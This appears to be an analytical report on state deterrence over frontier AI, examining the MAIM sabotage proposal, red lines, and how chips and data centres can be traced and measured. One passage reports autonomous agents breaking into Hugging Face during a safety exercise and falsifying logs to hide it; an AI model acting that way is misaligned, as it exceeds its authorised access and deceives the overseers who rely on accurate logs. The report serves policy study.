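# Observing and verifying frontier AI development as a condition for deterrence between states

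## Deterrence by threat of sabotage and why it depends on information

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, released or unreleased. The United States and China lead in building them, and the major American laboratories openly aim to build human-level AI or superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans in nearly every cognitive domain. Some strategists expect that governments will not wait for a rival to build such AI first. They propose that each state threaten to sabotage any foreign project that comes too close to building it, so that all of them hold back.

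Deterrence means dissuading another party from an act by threatening harmful consequences. To deter an act, a state must be able to find out whether it is under way, which is harder with AI than with most weapons. As Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) put it in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and existing assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two states can therefore look at the same evidence and disagree about which is ahead.

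### The MAIM proposal

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out the best-known plan for this kind of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper describes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals answer any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with "preventive sabotage".

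Hendrycks and his co-authors start from the premise that sole possession of superintelligence would give a state a strategic monopoly on power. Such a state could invent and field new weapons faster than others could respond, perhaps even disarming its rivals' nuclear forces, and could grow its economy by using AI agents in place of skilled workers. The most likely route to superintelligence is what they call an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research and development in which AI systems design their successors. A state that began a recursion a few months ahead might gain a lead that nobody could close. The states left behind would put little trust in promises of good behaviour. They would also have reason to fear a project whose developers lost control of it, whatever those developers intended.

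*Superintelligence Strategy* infers from this that each state will watch its rivals' AI projects and act against any that looks like a bid for monopoly, escalating from covert sabotage to overt cyberattack, then physical attack, and finally broader hostilities that reach beyond AI. Escalating in steps gives the other side chances to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivalry will produce this threat anyway, and they recommend making it more stable through communication between the rivals, data centres built far from towns, and eventually agreed inspection.

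These are two different claims, a forecast and a recommendation, and critics have sometimes answered one when they meant the other. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, separates them and breaks the forecast into three steps. First, China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Second, it must act forcefully enough to delay American AI development by at least six months. Third, the United States must back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney puts the chance of the first step at about 70% and of each of the other two, given the steps before, at about 60%, for a combined chance of roughly 25%. These figures are one analyst's judgement, and multiplying them treats the steps as largely independent, though Delaney notes that China will be less willing to act if it expects the United States to hit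 back. The breakdown still helps show where information matters, because part of Delaney's confidence in the first step comes from his view that China will track American progress closely and that a takeoff would be slow enough for China to notice.

Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful that states would act at all. Superintelligence remains theoretical, policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war to stop another from doing something that looks harmless. But they think intervention would become much more likely if it were evident that the rival's leading systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AI improving AI. Evidence therefore affects whether a government is willing to act, as well as when it acts.

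### Prevention and retaliation

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return. The two are less alike than the name suggests. MAD works through retaliation, and *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) lists a clear red line, the nuclear attack itself, among the things that make it stable. A red line is the activity or capability that a state says, or implies, will trigger its response. A nuclear strike is a discrete event that hardly anyone could overlook. A government whose forces can survive the first strike can also wait until it is sure what has happened before it retaliates.

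Under MAIM, a state cannot wait in this way. If the premise about monopoly is right, a state that holds back until its rival has superintelligence may no longer be able to respond. It has to act against an unfinished project, after judging what that project is and how much time remains. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this difference and compare MAIM with American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. They argue, however, that poor visibility is a danger of the race itself and not of their proposal. Whichever is to blame, the state deciding whether to act needs the same information.

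Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that its attempt will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that even success would leave it worse off. MAIM's lower rungs are denial, because the rival loses the project. The top rung, which includes attacks on assets unrelated to AI, extends to punishment. Denial tends to be more stable and less likely to escalate, but it requires better intelligence, because a state must find a project before it can stop it, whereas it can punish a country without knowing where the laboratory is.

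*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a later paper for the research organisation RAND, puts less weight on stopping the rival. It draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry and looks to resilience to deter AI-fuelled conflict. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans.) A state that expected to ride out a rival's breakthrough would have less need to know exactly when it was coming. But anyone who fully accepts the monopoly premise could not expect to ride out such a breakthrough.

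### Seven conditions, two of them about information

A month after the MAIM paper appeared, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, tested the proposal against established work on deterrence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets out seven conditions a deterrent must meet. The two in italics concern what the deterring state can find out about its rival.

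1. *The rival cannot carry out the unwanted act without crossing the red line.*
2. *The deterring state can monitor the red line.*
3. The deterring state can communicate the line clearly.
4. It has a credible capability to carry out its threat.
5. It has a credible will to do so.
6. The cost it threatens outweighs what the rival stands to gain.
7. The rival responds to costs and benefits.

Abecassis illustrates the scheme with Taiwan. The United States leaves its intentions partly ambiguous, but the implicit red line is a large-scale Chinese attack on the island. Both conditions about information hold almost by default, because China could not seize Taiwan by force without crossing that line, and the attack would be obvious without espionage.

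For AI, it is hard to draw a line that is both close to the feared development and easy to observe. Fully automated AI research, which Hendrycks has offered as an example of a line, is close to the danger. But it would take place inside a rival's laboratory, and little margin may remain by the time anyone detects it. A line at something large and physical would be easier to watch, but a rival might reach superintelligence without crossing it, and many harmless projects would cross it every year. MIRI adds that frontier capabilities advance broadly. A model built for programming will probably be good at AI research too, whether or not its developers intended that. The developers themselves often cannot predict how good it will be, and a foreign government has to make the same prediction from a distance.

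Abecassis also judges MAIM mostly unfavourably on the other conditions. He expects sabotage to delay a project, not stop it, and delay alone may not deter a state that believes its survival is at stake. His evidence includes tabletop exercises, a sample he calls limited, in which covert sabotage slowed both sides but halted neither. But he considers MAIM's major fault to be its lack of red lines that are clear, effective and possible to monitor, and he thinks any repair would have to begin there.

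Deterrence also depends on the rival knowing what the deterring state will do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, and that, as in nuclear security, there may always be someone who has not heard of it. They also expect any such regime to be temporary, because hardware and algorithms will keep improving.

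### What there is to observe

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training is the computation that adjusts them, using enormous amounts of data, until the model performs well. Developers usually begin with one long run, called pre-training. Post-training is further work on the resulting model, such as rewarding it for correct solutions to problems, and can make it considerably more capable. Inference is the use of a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks.

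All of these consume compute, which Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, defines as the chips, data centres and electricity that a laboratory runs. Specialists measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. An observer who knew the number of chips used, their speed, the length of the run and the share of the chips' capacity the developer used could multiply the four to get that total. Specialists measure the size of a computing site in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of an H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts.

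Chips and power therefore seem natural things for a foreign government to watch, because they are bulky and expensive, whereas a model's capability cannot be observed directly. But they can be an imprecise proxy for capability. Gan points out that serving customers, research on stronger models and research on safety all use the same chips. A count of chips gives an upper limit on what a laboratory could be doing with them, but does not show which of the three it is doing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognise this difficulty and want states to develop ways of distinguishing a destabilising project from a data centre that merely runs consumer services.

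### Observation as the weak point

Jason Ross Arnold has pressed this difficulty furthest. His essay of August 2025, AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), appeared in a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold accepts much of the strategic picture and thinks MAIM worth repairing, but he argues that both the United States and China are likely to fail at the observation on which it rests, for four reasons:

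- Compute, chips and data centres are poor proxies for progress towards superintelligence, because new algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient learning from data may matter as much.
- Progress may come in bursts too fast for a rival to detect, interpret and answer.
- Development will be decentralised across many laboratories, some with numerous sites, and this will stretch any intelligence service.
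- Close observation requires espionage, which can itself escalate the conflict, not least because a spy who can measure a rival's progress may also be able to steal it.

Arnold traces the other difficulties back to the choice of proxies, but some of them seem to be separate problems. An agency with a perfect indicator of progress would still have to check it at dozens of sites, and might do so a week too late. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because better indicators would not make monitoring faster, and states that agreed to tolerate some spying would still need reliable indicators. Arnold shows how observers could go wrong but does not estimate how often they would.

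An observer can make two kinds of error. In a missed advance, or false negative, it fails to detect a dangerous project in time, so the threat of sabotage has no effect. In a false alarm, or false positive, it concludes that a dangerous project exists when none does, and may attack a rival that was doing nothing out of the ordinary. In AI Frontiers, Arnold judged that either error could be existential for a state, meaning that the state could lose its independence or its standing as a power. Without better information, a government can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other.

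### Monitoring and verification

A government can get this information through monitoring or verification. Monitoring means learning about a rival by the government's own means and without the rival's consent, from satellite images, purchase records, intercepted messages or human sources. Verification means checking a rival's declarations, or its compliance with an agreement, by procedures that both sides have accepted. Gan examines one example, a verified pause in frontier development in a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In that scenario, each side declares its compute, inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres, and training runs take place only in clusters that have passed an audit. Satellites might help an outsider find a data centre, but inspectors could establish what ran inside it only if they had some kind of access.

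In its simplest form, MAIM relies on monitoring and needs no treaty. Its proponents hope that verification will come later and make the arrangement more stable. Delaney thinks the stability of any such regime over years depends crucially on verification, because a state that cannot be confident that its rival is complying has a reason to break out first.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular. To make the threat credible, a state must be able to see when its rival crosses the line that would trigger sabotage, and if it needs inspectors to see this, it cannot use the threat to get them in. It could instead threaten targets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, but Abecassis finds that this appears to be unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail. The circularity is less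 of a problem if a state can monitor its rival well enough without inspectors to make a rough threat against the largest and most visible projects. It could then offer to withdraw the threat in exchange for access. Abecassis would move the line to an earlier and more visible stage, such as the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, and accept that this would delay some of the other benefits of advanced AI.

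## What a state would have to know before it intervened

Moving the red line to an earlier stage would change what a government has to find out before it acts. A decision to sabotage a rival's AI project depends on at least seven separate facts, and the evidence for them can be physical, documentary or human. Physical evidence is anything an observer can photograph, count or measure. Documentary evidence includes invoices, test reports and messages. Human evidence comes from people who work on the project or supply it.

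| What the state must know | What could show it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| That a project exists | Construction, large chip orders, recruitment, leaks by staff | Physical, documentary, human |
| Where it is | Images of buildings, cooling plant and power lines; shipping records | Physical, documentary |
| Its scale | Size of the site, power drawn, number of chips bought | Physical, documentary |
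| Its purpose | Internal plans, public statements, insiders' accounts | Documentary, human |
| The capability reached | Test results, the model itself, researchers' judgement | Documentary, human |
| The rate of progress | A series of comparable test results, records of how the research was divided between people and AI | Documentary |
| Who controls it | Contracts, chains of command, security logs, insiders' accounts | Documentary, human |

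To plan a strike, an attacker needs to know that an AI project exists, where it is and how large it is. Whether the strike would be justified depends on the project's purpose, capability, rate of progress and control, which are hard to judge from a photograph of a building.

An agency that was 90% sure of each of the seven facts, and whose errors were independent, would be right about all of them only 48% of the time, so requiring all seven would set a very high bar. In practice the errors are linked, since one source inside the laboratory might settle several facts at once, or get several wrong. When a government chooses a red line, it decides which facts it will treat as sufficient, even if it can't establish the rest.

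### Purpose and control

Developers announce their purpose, but so many share the same ambition that their statements do not help an observer work out which of them is close to achieving it. Companies that need investors also have reasons to sound ambitious. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most frontier AI companies are planning for an intelligence recursion, and they quote the heads of the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI on how AI-led research could speed up progress. Chinese developers have begun to talk in a similar way. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

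Hendrycks and Khoja suggest another sign, which is when a state hardens its AI projects against attack, refuses transparency and carries on despite milder sabotage. They think this would give rivals ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions. But laboratories have ordinary reasons for tight security. Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft by rogue actors. A foreign agency may struggle to tell whether a laboratory is guarding against theft or sabotage, unless the protection takes a form that theft would not explain, such as moving a data centre deep underground.

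A state would need to know whether a government directs the project and whether the developers still control their AI. An incident in July 2026 suggests how hard it would be for outsiders to establish either. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. The agents ran on OpenAI models and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. According to OpenAI, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Had the target been a Chinese ministry, analysts in Beijing would have had to decide whether Washington had ordered the attack, and falsified logs could have made that harder.

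### Where to draw the line

A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a training run or a cluster of chips would trigger a response. It is the easiest trigger to verify. If the threshold applies to clusters, a state only has to find the cluster and establish its size. A threshold for training runs is harder to verify. Fifty thousand chips running for sixty days do as much computation as a hundred thousand running for thirty, and satellite images don't show how long a run lasts or what share of the chips it uses.

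The margin is wide, because a state could act while the data centre was still under construction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed something close to this in 2023. According to MIRI, he called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. A state would not need to know what the data centre was for under such a rule. But the rule would also catch ordinary AI services, and MIRI acknowledges that its own early line would forestall advanced AI development altogether. A threshold may also start to miss dangerous projects as compute becomes a weaker guide to capability.

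A line drawn at a tested capability is closer to what states fear. MIRI notes that the appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* lists several critical capabilities, including highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. To enforce such a line, a foreign government would need access to the model or to the developer's private test results. Even accurate results can go out of date quickly, because developers can improve a model after testing it, through post-training or scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). It is also uncertain how much time a state would have to act. Once a model has passed the test, its developer can copy its weights to other sites, so interrupting the training run would come too late.

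The virology example raises doubt about whether states would enforce such a line. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some of the most advanced systems, without safeguards, already exceeded expert-level performance on numerous virology benchmarks. A month later, MIRI asked why, apart from export controls, there were still no visible threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, and left the question for future work. One possible answer is that nobody had really crossed the line, because a benchmark measures knowledge and not what someone could do in a laboratory, although a rival accused of crossing it would make the same argument. Another is that covert sabotage may have taken place without being noticed.

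Of the lines at which a state might intervene, an intelligence recursion is the closest to superintelligence, and the state would need to know the most to tell that it had been crossed. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish it from the AI-assisted research that laboratories already do, and they illustrate it with 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace. Both kinds of research could run on the same chips in the same building. They differ in how much of the work humans do, which an observer could hardly see from outside.

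An agency would need the project's records or a source on its staff. Hendrycks and colleagues think such access is easy to get at most companies, because a single undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service, would be enough. But messages between employees reveal only what the employees know, and in a laboratory where AI systems do the research, employees could know less and less of what is happening.

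Hendrycks has said that a recursion would probably take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it, though others expect it to move faster. Either way, a state would have little time to intervene. MIRI describes a short "breakout" distance between an acceptable use, such as autonomous software development, and a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Even in the modest case that Hendrycks and colleagues consider, a tenfold speed-up of research overall, the rival would make ten months of progress at the ordinary rate for each month an agency spent confirming its suspicions.

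### Gradual progress and general capabilities

MIRI also objects to the recursion line because it expects AI to advance gradually, much as an aggressor in a territorial dispute can take land in slices that are each too small to justify a war. Each generation of models speeds up its developers' research somewhat more than the one before. Suppose that AI systems do a tenth of a laboratory's research this year, a third next year and two-thirds the year after. Even if the laboratory hid nothing, a rival government might find every step alarming but see no date that stood out as the one on which to send saboteurs.

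A government could instead set its threshold for intervention at the capabilities that make an intelligence recursion possible. But general AI progress also produces those capabilities, so an observer cannot rule out a threat by learning that a project's purpose is innocent. MIRI thinks this conflicts with *Superintelligence Strategy*, which seems to imply that states can benefit from safe AI progress while avoiding escalation.

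MIRI is right that the boundary would be arbitrary, but an arbitrary boundary can still work. Speed limits set a more or less arbitrary cutoff on a continuous scale, and they work tolerably well because drivers and police can both measure speed. MIRI's objection is much stronger if nobody can reliably measure how far a laboratory has automated its research.

### What developers can measure themselves

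In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Humans still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the ratings could contain errors that the models share.

In the same month, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of development. Both findings can be true, since AI systems may have taken over work that was never the main obstacle, or the steps that humans still perform may delay everything else. A foreign agency that had stolen only the index would see the AI-led share grow more than 26-fold in six months and might think a recursion was close, while an agency that had only the finding about pace might see little reason for alarm. A share of 26% also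 doesn't mean that Anthropic has gone about a quarter of the way to a recursion, because the remaining work may be harder to automate and a recursion would also require the human supervisors to step back.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's capability by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. Developing a new frontier model takes teams months, so the measure becomes unreliable well below the task lengths that would matter most for spotting a recursion.

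Anthropic can consult all of its own records and question its own staff. A foreign agency would have only fragments of the same material, and MIRI adds that it would have to interpret how foreign researchers felt about their progress. Countries behind the frontier may face another difficulty. Mint's *AI race* reports that Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the type of risk American companies were debating. If it is not that advanced, Chinese analysts will have little domestic experience to compare with an American laboratory's records.

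Chinese institutions have begun to write about AI speeding up its own development. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI, according to Mint. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion and threaten human survival. As jacquesthibs points out, the article does not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. An American official could learn from the article that people close to the Chinese leadership take the danger seriously, but not what level of automation would lead Beijing to act.

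### Precise and ambiguous lines

Hendrycks and Khoja would not regard that uncertainty as enough to make deterrence fail. They argue that deterrence works by shaping a rival's perception of risk, which a state can do without announcing a precise line in advance. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has taken down the American power grid. Loose legal terms such as "reasonable" also constrain behaviour. Hendrycks and Khoja do reject "AGI" as a trigger, because they consider the term too vague to guide anyone. They would start with a rough line and have the states clarify it through continuing talks.

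Ambiguity does help deter a rival from advancing in small steps, because a rival that does not know where the line is cannot safely stop just short of it. In the cyber example, however, the ambiguity is about how much damage would bring a nuclear response. If a cyberattack cut power across the eastern United States, Washington would know that something had happened, although it might need time to identify the attacker. With AI, the deterring state may be unsure both where its line should lie and whether the rival has reached it. The comparison with law is also incomplete. Vague legal terms work partly because a court hears evidence and decides what they mean in a particular case, and rival states have no such court.

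Hendrycks and Khoja expect that, as a last resort, a state could use early acts of sabotage to show a rival that it has crossed a line. That works only if the rival recognizes the sabotage. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues recommend some cyberattacks because training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which gives an attacker cover. A developer whose run went badly might blame a software fault and carry on. In reply to a related objection, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of sabotage can deter even when nobody can identify the saboteur. This may be true of the general risk, but a developer cannot learn which activity provoked an attack if the attack looks like an accident. The saboteur would have to identify itself, or at least make clear that the damage was deliberate, and accept a greater risk of retaliation.

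Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, would replace the single line with graded levels of response. His institute has links to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The South China Morning Post reported his proposal in September 2026, and 최, in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, summarised that report for the South Korean news agency Newspim. Liu argues that AI is developing too quickly to fix a clear boundary between safe and dangerous, so he wants the response to adjust as the risk changes. China and the United States would need common criteria for how much autonomy is dangerous, which model behaviour counts as a security incident, and when to slow or stop training, but they would not have to share core technology or model parameters.

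Each of those criteria is a kind of line, so Liu's scheme would give observers more to measure, but most mistakes would do less harm. A government that moved up one level too early might ask an unnecessary question or request a pause, whereas a mistake about a single line tied to sabotage could mean attacking a rival needlessly. MAIM also has graded responses, but the first step above espionage is covert sabotage. In 최's account, Liu proposes a way for the two countries to manage risk together and does not discuss attacks.

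The Center for American Progress, a Washington policy institute, wants the two governments to negotiate a definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI that would lead them to slow development. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* would postpone negotiating red lines until gradual confidence-building had restored a minimum of trust. Hendrycks and Khoja expect transparency to let states commit to earlier and more precise red lines than they could enforce by spying. On either view, the most precise lines would come late in the relationship, and until then each state would have to rely on its own judgement.

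An incident may be easier to define than a level of capability. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger for notifying the other country would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shut down a hospital. The victim of such an incident would often have evidence without needing a spy in the laboratory. But these triggers are designed for reporting accidents, and a developer could carry out an intelligence recursion inside its own data centres without setting off any of them.

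## Finding data centres and chips from outside

The data centres where a developer might attempt a recursion are much easier to observe than the research itself. A large one takes up a lot of land, draws as much power as a city and releases nearly all of it as heat, and its chips come from a handful of factories. An outside observer can trace chips from the factories to estimate how many exist and who bought them, or look for the buildings. Doing both is better, because a large gap between the chips sold and the chips located could mean that somebody is hiding chips.

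Most of the public evidence comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and secret sources, so Epoch's findings are roughly a minimum for what a major power could learn.

### Following the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) traces the supply of frontier AI chips to very few companies. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that AI chips need. An observer who tracks these companies' output can put an upper limit on how many frontier chips exist. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could build a secret factory for such chips today, because it would be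 too large and complex.

China is a partial exception, since Huawei designs its own Ascend chips and Chinese firms are starting to produce HBM. But shortages also limit what Huawei can make. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as it can get from Chinese suppliers in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. That makes a secret Chinese build-up on the American scale unlikely, though 11% of Nvidia's output would be enough for several very large data centres.

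The next step is to work out who bought the chips. Manufacturers rarely publish the number they sell, so Epoch AI estimates it from their revenue and analysts' estimates of prices, then divides the total among buyers. Epoch's *Methodology* starts from Nvidia's statements that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies. Epoch uses analysts' figures to split that half between the companies, and checks the result against their capital spending. For example, analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 11%. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, the proportion of Meta's capital spending going to Nvidia would have fallen while Meta was spending heavily on AI, so Epoch raised the estimate to about 13%.

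Using these data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the company that owns them. They write of chips, but the figures appear to be H100-equivalents, because Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center* gives the same total in that unit for the end of March 2026. Epoch attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

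A Chinese analyst learns more from this work than an American one. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and they report their spending to investors every quarter. For China, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives only one figure for the whole country, with no breakdown by company. That figure is probably too low, because it leaves out chips smuggled into China in breach of American export controls. Smuggled Nvidia chips should still appear in Nvidia's revenue, but under other customers, so the worldwide total could be about right even if China's share is wrong.

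Knowing who owns the chips does not show where they are, either. American companies build data centres abroad, and Chinese companies can rent computing capacity outside China. Chips may also not be running in a data centre until months after Nvidia records their sale, because it records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers.

### Finding and measuring the buildings

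The search for a data centre usually begins with a written lead, such as a company announcement, a local news story or a social media post. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre catalogue describes a case in Mississippi. The researchers had read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, so they looked through satellite images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon data centre that they had already identified in Indiana. The researchers also found an Amazon site and a Microsoft one by accident while looking for a Meta site in Ohio.

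From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch distinguishes it by a combination of features:

- Cooling equipment, which usually stands beside the building or on its roof and consists of rectangular units with fans on top.
- Backup generators, which are usually diesel-powered and stand in a row along the building.
- A substation, where the site connects to the electricity grid. In China, substations often have a building over them, but the cables coming out are still visible.

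Once Epoch's researchers have found a site, they estimate its power from its cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so the capacity of the cooling plant indicates how much computing equipment the building can hold. The researchers collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how capacity relates to features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of the fans. They multiply the capacity of one unit by the number of units, then divide by a factor that allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The result is the site's IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment alone.

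At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document listed a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to almost exactly the same capacity. Other estimates are rougher. In theory the true capacity could be half or twice the estimate, although Epoch reckons its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time. Misidentifying the equipment can also cause large errors. Epoch at first mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

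Analysts can check the images against permits and company records. In the United States, a developer normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators or gas turbines, and the application may give their number and capacity, the address, the owner and blueprints. Companies sometimes publish a site's power or number of chips. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, Epoch had six estimates of the power of each building, based on evidence that included the substations, cooling equipment and gas turbines. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147.

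The last step is to estimate compute from power, which requires knowing the type of chip inside the data centre. Satellites cannot show this, so unless the owner has disclosed the chip type, Epoch infers it from what the company was buying at the time.

### A Chinese example

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies these methods to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Images show workers clearing the land in October 2023. By June 2025 the first building was complete, and some of its cooling fans appeared as coloured smears, a sign that they were turning. In March 2026 water vapour above its cooling towers suggested that the building was still running. A second building had a crane over it that month, but by May its fans were turning and cars were parked outside. A third began operating in August. Epoch estimates that the campus then had 170 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equivalent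 to 81,000 H100 chips.

A foreign government following these images would have had about 20 months' notice of the first building. Of all the evidence a state might want before intervening, construction probably gives the longest warning. The estimate of compute is less certain, because it relies on Epoch's view that the chips are Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C and on reports of how full the racks are. These chips need far more electricity than the newest American ones for the same computation. A government that measured Horinger's 170 megawatts accurately, but assumed its chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the largest American site, would estimate about 200,000 H100-equivalents, roughly two and a half times Epoch's figure.

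### What the public catalogue covers

Epoch AI now lists 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. The five with the most power are all in the United States.

| Site | Owner of the chips | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
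| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten wrote in July 2026 that the catalogued sites held 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. They cited a 2025 edition of the catalogue, and the share has risen since that edition. Epoch AI estimated it at 26% for the end of March 2026, and its *AI data centers* put it at 44% by September. The latest figure is 46%, for 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows exactly how much AI compute the world has.

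The speed of that increase suggests that much of the capacity was missing because Epoch had not yet examined it or because it had not been built, not because it was hidden. Epoch also mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, and it acknowledges that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. The uncatalogued 54% is therefore a poor guide to how much a state could conceal if it tried.

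Coverage of China is a more serious weakness. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation that draws on Epoch's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites in the September edition were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of what researchers can verify from open sources. Epoch's 1.12 million H100-equivalents for China would fill about fourteen campuses the size of Horinger. American intelligence agencies presumably know of more Chinese sites than Epoch does, but they have less of the paperwork that makes American sites easy to study.

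### The 10-megawatt floor

Smaller sites are harder to tell apart from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an observer can still find most facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, if nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, detection becomes much harder.

Their explanation is again based on cooling. A facility with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so the array would look out of place. A facility with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A facility with 100 H100s fits into a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

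Electricity records have a similar limit. Unlike most offices and shops, data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An agency might investigate every site above the higher threshold, but hardly every site above the lower one. Unlike satellite imagery, electricity records also require the cooperation of the electricity companies, which a rival state would be unlikely to allow.

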